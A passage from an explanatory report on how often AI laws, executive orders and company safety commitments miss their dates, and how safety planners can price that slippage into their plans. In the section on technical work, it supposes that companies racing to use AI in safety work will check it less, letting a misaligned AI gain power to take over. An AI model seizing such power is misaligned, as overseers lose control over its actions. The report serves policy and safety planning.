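| Duty in a passed law that needs unfinished standards or rules | 50% | 70% | 90% | 12 to 24 months | 50% |
| Standards, guidance and rules that others must write | 50% | 70% | 90% | 6 to 18 months | 25% |
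| Task in an executive order, under the same president | 10% | 35% | 60% | 1 to 3 months | 15% |
| Promised bill | 50% | 70% | 85% | 2 years or more | 45% |
| Company promise to publish something or finish a task | 20% | 35% | 60% | 3 to 6 months, or never | 35% |
| Company promise to stop or hold back a model | 30% | 60% | 85% | No date | 60% |

The most important choice in the table is to split passed laws into two rows. Of the five AI Act duties that companies could meet without a harmonised standard, only the marking of output from existing systems started late. The duties that needed unfinished standards or rules, in the EU and in Colorado, all slipped. A single rate for all AI laws would overstate slippage in the first group and understate it in the second.

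The range for executive orders is wide because it draws on very different orders. Agencies may have met every early deadline in Biden's order, but they had missed three of four in Trump's. Trump's June 2026 order adds one success, since officials finished the framework for reviewing new models by the 1 August date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All these rates assume that the signing president stays in office. After a change of party, a planner should expect any continuing duty on companies to end, as happened with Biden's reporting rule.

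The slippage rate for promised bills has the weakest evidence. Studies of other fields found that governing parties at least partly fulfil 59% of their pledges, which suggests that about 40% fail outright, but the studies did not measure lateness. The AI evidence comes from six countries at very different stages. The central rate of 70% mainly reflects that only South Korea and Japan passed a general law roughly when expected.

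For company documents and tasks, a planner should start from a slippage rate of about 35%. About 39% of company climate targets failed or disappeared from view. In AI, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories published no proper framework, and Anthropic fell short on two of eight goals. Combining these, with the climate rate again weighted as 10 cases, gives (10 × 0.39 + 10) / (10 + 28) = 37%, rounded to 35%. A planner who depends on one of the leading developers should start nearer 20%, since most of the companies that published nothing were smaller.

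For promises to hold back a model, the formula gives a slippage rate of 49%. The table uses 60% because holding back a model costs a company more than reporting emissions does, and because weakening one promise can lead to weakening others. The estimate covers only promises, but companies can also hold a model back when no clear rule requires it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### What forecasters expected

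Public forecasts could help check these rates, but few are about slippage. No known question on a forecasting platform asked whether the EU would postpone its high-risk duties, so there is no crowd forecast for the largest delay in the record.

Most of the existing forecasting questions ask whether a law will pass. PhilippSchoenegger (2021), a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, asked when the EU would pass its AI Act. The community forecast 30 May 2024, and the Act passed on 21 May. It is unclear whether forecasters settled on their date years ahead, which would make an error of nine days impressive, or only after the European Parliament had voted in March 2024, which would not.

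The same doubt applies to *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). Forecasters gave a 99% chance that it would, and the published Act did contain such rules. But negotiators had agreed on them in December 2023, seven months before the question closed, so a late forecast required little insight.

Forecasters were also right to doubt Congress. In about October 2025, Metaculus users gave the United States a 1% to 2% chance of passing a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026, and no general AI law had passed by then. This was fairly easy to predict, because less than three months remained and there was no agreed text.

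Specialists made more useful predictions, though they rarely attached probabilities. In August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force, Zenner warned that the slow growth of the Commission's AI Office would make the Act's tight deadlines "very hard to meet". He was right about the code of practice, the high-risk guidelines and the template for monitoring plans. Anyone who read his list then had two years to plan for late guidance before the high-risk duties were due.

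Predictions about the postponement were less certain. When talks on the amendment began, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treated the delay as an open question. A commentary on Mondaq predicted the amendment by the end of 2026, but it became law in July. Legislators can act faster than expected when a deadline is close, though in this case they were passing a delay.

Official deadlines can also mislead specialists. Before the 11 March 2026 deadline for the Commerce Department's list of state laws, the law firm Baker Botts told readers that people would watch the list's scope closely. Six weeks after the deadline, the department still had not published the list, and the Federal Trade Commission's spokesman was promising that agency's own overdue statement "very soon".

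Anthropic is unusual in stating beforehand how confident it is that it will meet its goals. It was "highly confident" that it would finish its report on customer data and begin its first security projects, and it did both no more than a day late. It was only moderately confident that it would finish its system for finding jailbreaks, but it did so almost three months early.

Its one clear miss was in testing how well its alignment checks work, although it had been highly confident of meeting most of its alignment goal. Four goals are too few to judge how reliable its confidence estimates are. But if more companies and regulators published such estimates with their deadlines, planners could learn whose deadlines to trust.

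## How should a safety plan that relies on regulation allow for slippage?

How much slippage matters depends on the plan. A plan to stop dangerous training runs by treaty fails if governments never sign it, but a team studying how to detect deception in AI models can continue its work regardless of what parliaments do.

### Which strategies need a rule on time?

The table ranks five common strategies by how much they depend on a rule being in place on time, from most to least. The ranking is a judgement, and real plans often combine several strategies.

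| Strategy | What it needs | If the rule is a year late |
|---|---|---|
| International pause | Rival governments agree and can check on each other | Companies keep building, and little of the plan is left |
| Mandatory testing or licensing | A law, usable tests and a staffed regulator | A year of models goes out unchecked, but later ones can still face tests |
| If-then commitments | Companies keep their promises, perhaps only if rivals must do the same | Cheap precautions continue, but costly ones may not |
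| Liability | Courts that make companies pay for harm | Injured people can still sue under older law |
| Technical work inside companies | Staff, computing power and time | The work continues, perhaps with less time to finish |

The most detailed plan for an international slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this plan, Plan A, as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

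The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a "wish list". A planner who relies on such a deal therefore needs a separate estimate of its likelihood.

Other plans assume less political will, such as Plan C, in which a responsible company does what it can with little help from governments. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough research notes on what that company should work on, including which decisions it should change if events unfold unexpectedly.

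A company can make an if-then commitment alone, but whether it keeps the commitment can still depend on regulation. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because governments had not acted as it hoped. Holden Karnofsky, a senior employee, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year, so he was already trying to replace the commitment during most of 2025, while others may have been relying on it.

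Technical work is the part of a safety plan that depends least on regulation. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes building safeguards that let a company catch and correct a misaligned model, even if nobody knows how to align one reliably on the first attempt. A company can do this without waiting for legislation.

Such work still takes time, and regulation is one way to get that time. Cotra said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their own safety work. Checking everything the AI does slows a company down, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to check less, which may give a misaligned AI the power to take over.

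*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* bases its strategy on alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects and information security, and argues that progress on any of them improves the odds. Only standards and monitoring clearly call for rules from outside the company, so a late law would damage this strategy much less than it would damage Plan A.

### Putting a number on the rule

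A planner can start by writing down the rule, the date it is due, and the latest date it could take effect with the plan still working. The slack is the time between the two dates. For example, if a law is due to require independent tests of the most capable models from 1 January 2028, and a plan needs those tests by 1 July 2028, the slack is six months.

The planner then estimates four chances, each on the assumption that the earlier steps went well. The figures here are only illustrative.

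| Question | Chance |
|---|---|
| Will the law survive, without repeal or withdrawal? | 0.9 |
| Will it apply by 1 July 2028? | 0.6 |
| Will it still require independent tests? | 0.7 |
| Will a regulator enforce it? | 0.8 |

The plan gets its tests only if all four answers are yes. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.30, even though each answer is more likely to be yes than no.

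Estimates for an actual plan should start with how often that kind of commitment slips, then adjust for the slack between the original date and the date the plan needs. If a commitment has a 70% chance of missing its original date and the plan has six months of slack, the chance of missing the date the plan needs is lower than 70%, because a delay of less than six months would still meet it.

The calculation also shows that effort would help most in getting the law to arrive in time. Raising the chance of that from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the result from 30% to 40%, while making the law's survival certain lifts it only to 34%.

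*We need breadth first AI safety plans* applies the same reasoning to the safety plan Google published in April 2025. The paper lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any one of them fails. Even if the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a plan look worse than it is. Adding more steps pushes the estimate towards zero, particularly if the planner forgets that a later step is easier once the earlier ones have succeeded. The planner may also overlook other ways to reach the same goal. If a court case or another country's law could produce the tests, the planner should include that route in the estimate.

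### When failures are linked

A change of government can threaten a law's survival, date, content and enforcement all at once. Suppose politics is equally likely to be supportive or hostile, with these chances in each case:

| Step | Supportive | Hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Arrives in time | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Keeps the duty | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
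| Enforced | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the chance that all four succeed rises from 30% to 42% because the failures now tend to happen together, which leaves more cases in which nothing goes wrong.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the estimate, because legislators sometimes meet a deadline by weakening the requirements. If a law that arrives on time has only a 50% chance of keeping the tests and a late one is certain to keep them, the average chance of keeping them is still 70%. But the plan needs a law that is on time, intact and enforced, and the chance of that falls to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 22%.

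The links matter even more when a planner counts on a second law as a backup. If two laws each have a 42% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If both depend on the same political climate, that chance falls to 55%. A technical measure that does not depend on politics would be a better backup even if its own chance were only 40%, because the chance that either it or the first law succeeds would be 65%.

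### What faster AI progress does to a delay

If AI progress doubles in speed, the EU's 16-month postponement of its duties for listed high-risk uses would cover 32 months of progress at the old pace.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether such a doubling had happened there, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

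The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The result depended on the method, so the table applies several of METR's figures to the same 16-month delay.

| Speed compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of the alternative methods | 18 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included | 22 |
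| 1.9 | Main measurement | 30 |
| 2.9 | Highest of the alternative methods | 46 |

A law usually covers the whole industry, so 1.4 may be a better guide than 1.9. But METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this, and its benchmarks are running out of difficult questions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how well findings from tasks with clear answers apply to messier work.

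Faster AI could also speed up safety research, which would offset part of the harm from a late rule. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. The months in the table therefore measure how far capabilities advance during a delay, not how much risk increases.

The acceleration may not continue. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger who keeps the page points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit later, from training its models to reason at length. If so, planners should still use the faster pace but have less reason to expect another doubling.

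Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so if AI is doubling the overall pace, it must be speeding up that work by much more than two times. Cotra roughly estimates ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

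In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before. Davidson is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers could run short of computing power for experiments, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

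These forecasts can change quickly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August the group said its forecasts had hardly moved. Even its most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. The group names that report as the biggest reason for its new dates, so the forecasts do not independently support METR's estimate.

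Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It has an interest in investors believing this, but it also warns that "speed itself could become an important risk factor".

A planner can allow for all this by tying the date a rule is needed to a capability rather than to the calendar. Suppose a test must be compulsory before AI can do a certain dangerous task, which is 24 months away at the old pace. A law due in 18 months has six months of slack. If progress doubles in speed, the task is 12 months away, and the law will be six months too late even if it takes effect on time. The slack disappears once progress is a third faster, a speedup near the bottom of METR's range.

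If the 2027 forecasts are right, several dates that governments still describe as on track may be too late for a plan concerned with automated AI research. Britain hopes to agree AI safety principles at the G20 summit in November 2027, and the EU's duties for listed high-risk uses start the following month. If the forecasts are several years too early, both dates would leave ample time. It makes sense to test a plan against both cases.

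### Comparing the responses

The table uses the earlier example of a law with a 30% chance of delivering the tests and shows what different responses might add. The effects are again illustrative, and the last two rows assume that the alternative is not linked to the law.

| Response | Assumed effect | Chance that the plan gets what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% |
| Set an earlier date | Arrival in time rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 40% |
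| Draft the law so that it is harder to postpone or weaken | Arrival rises to 0.7 and keeping the duty to 0.8 | 40% |
| Use an existing power as well | A 25% chance that officials use it well and in time | 48% |
| Prepare a technical fallback | A 40% chance that it is good enough | 58% |

An earlier date adds slack only if the people responsible can meet it. The EU's experience with standards suggests that an unrealistic date can lead to a postponement. The best duties to bring forward are those that companies can meet on their own, such as giving a regulator the results of tests they already run.

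Legislators can draft a law so that one unfinished part doesn't delay the rest. The law could require outside tests under an official standard but let developers use a simpler published method until the standard is ready. The simpler method might be worse, but the duty to test would take effect, and companies that disliked the method would have a reason to help finish the standard. The law could also set separate dates for duties that don't need a standard, so that legislators have less reason to postpone those duties along with the others.

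Another option is to require an explanation on the due date if a commitment has not been met. Anthropic has promised either to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI by 15 January 2027 or to explain why it decided not to. This makes silence on the date a clear breach, although the commitment can still slip. A later legislature can also change the law, however carefully it is drafted.

Governments can use existing powers without waiting for a new law, as the US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed. Demanding information is less drastic than such an order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argues that legislators should see METR's full report. That could give them the redacted evidence on acceleration without a new statute. But a plan that relies on existing powers depends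 on who holds office and whether they want to act.

Fallbacks work best when they offer different ways to succeed. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* gives an example from Google's plan, which can get past one step if Google can align an AI that helps with later alignment work, or if misalignment in that AI is easy to spot. A second law gives much less protection if legislators could postpone it in the same vote as the first.

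A fallback also needs a trigger, an event that makes the planner switch to it. The planner has to decide whether to switch early enough to have the fallback ready when the plan needs it. In the example, the plan needs tests by 1 July 2028. If arranging voluntary tests with companies would take nine months, the planner has to decide by 1 October 2027. The law isn't due until three months after that, so the planner can't wait to see whether it starts on time.

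Early signs of slippage are therefore suitable triggers. The planner might switch if no draft standard exists by mid-2027, if the regulator has no budget for inspectors, or if a government proposes a new date. Each is easy to check and leaves little room for argument.

Triggers based on what AI can do are harder to use. METR, for example, had doubts about whether Anthropic's July models were still below its research threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, which will make such triggers even less reliable. Planners who have to use them should set them well below the dangerous level and act when a test is inconclusive, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

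### Should planners assume that no rule will come?

Some safety work assumes that governments will do little. The case for this is that technical safeguards are still useful if a law passes, while a plan that relies only on the law provides no protection if it doesn't. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, there may also be no time to start over after a bill fails.

Others worry that planning for failure makes it more likely. Legislators may spend their effort elsewhere if safety experts tell them a bill has little chance, and companies can cite technical plans as proof that they need no regulation. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* defends such plans but warns that good ones could give people an excuse to call for "full speed ahead", which would be disastrous if the plans then failed. It still favours being open about them.

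Lifland and colleagues respond to forecasts of shorter AI timelines by asking for more government action. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a safety plan without regulation has little chance of working. Someone who expects methods such as Anthropic's bumpers to work can rely on governments much less.

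Some people concerned about AI don't want the most ambitious rules. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of Plan A argues that attempting the plan would fail to achieve its supporters' goals and would destroy other things the critic values. On that view, failing to reach an international agreement might be no loss.

Defenders of the EU's postponement can argue that a late rule companies are able to follow is better than one that arrives on time but that they can't follow. Whether they are right depends on how much time is left before the rule is needed. Suppose a hurried rule has a 90% chance of arriving in time and a 30% chance of being useful, while a careful rule has a 50% chance of arriving in time and an 80% chance of being useful. The careful rule is better, because it has a 40% chance of being both timely and useful, compared with 27% for the hurried one. If faster AI progress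 cuts the careful rule's chance of arriving in time to 30%, its combined chance falls to 24%, and the hurried rule becomes slightly better.

No study cited here measures how much planning for failure reduces the chance of passing a law, but a planner can work out how large that effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit of a fallback. Suppose a law has a 30% chance of delivering what a plan needs, and a fallback would succeed in 40% of the cases where the law does not. The plan then has a 58% chance of success. If preparing the fallback cut the law's chance to 20%, the total would still be 52%, well above the 30% from relying on the law alone.

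The objection is much stronger when the fallback is weak. If the fallback would work only 10% of the time and preparing it had the same effect on the law, the total would be 28%, slightly worse than having no fallback. Planners should therefore be most wary of fallbacks that reassure politicians but probably would not work, such as a voluntary pledge that companies can rewrite.
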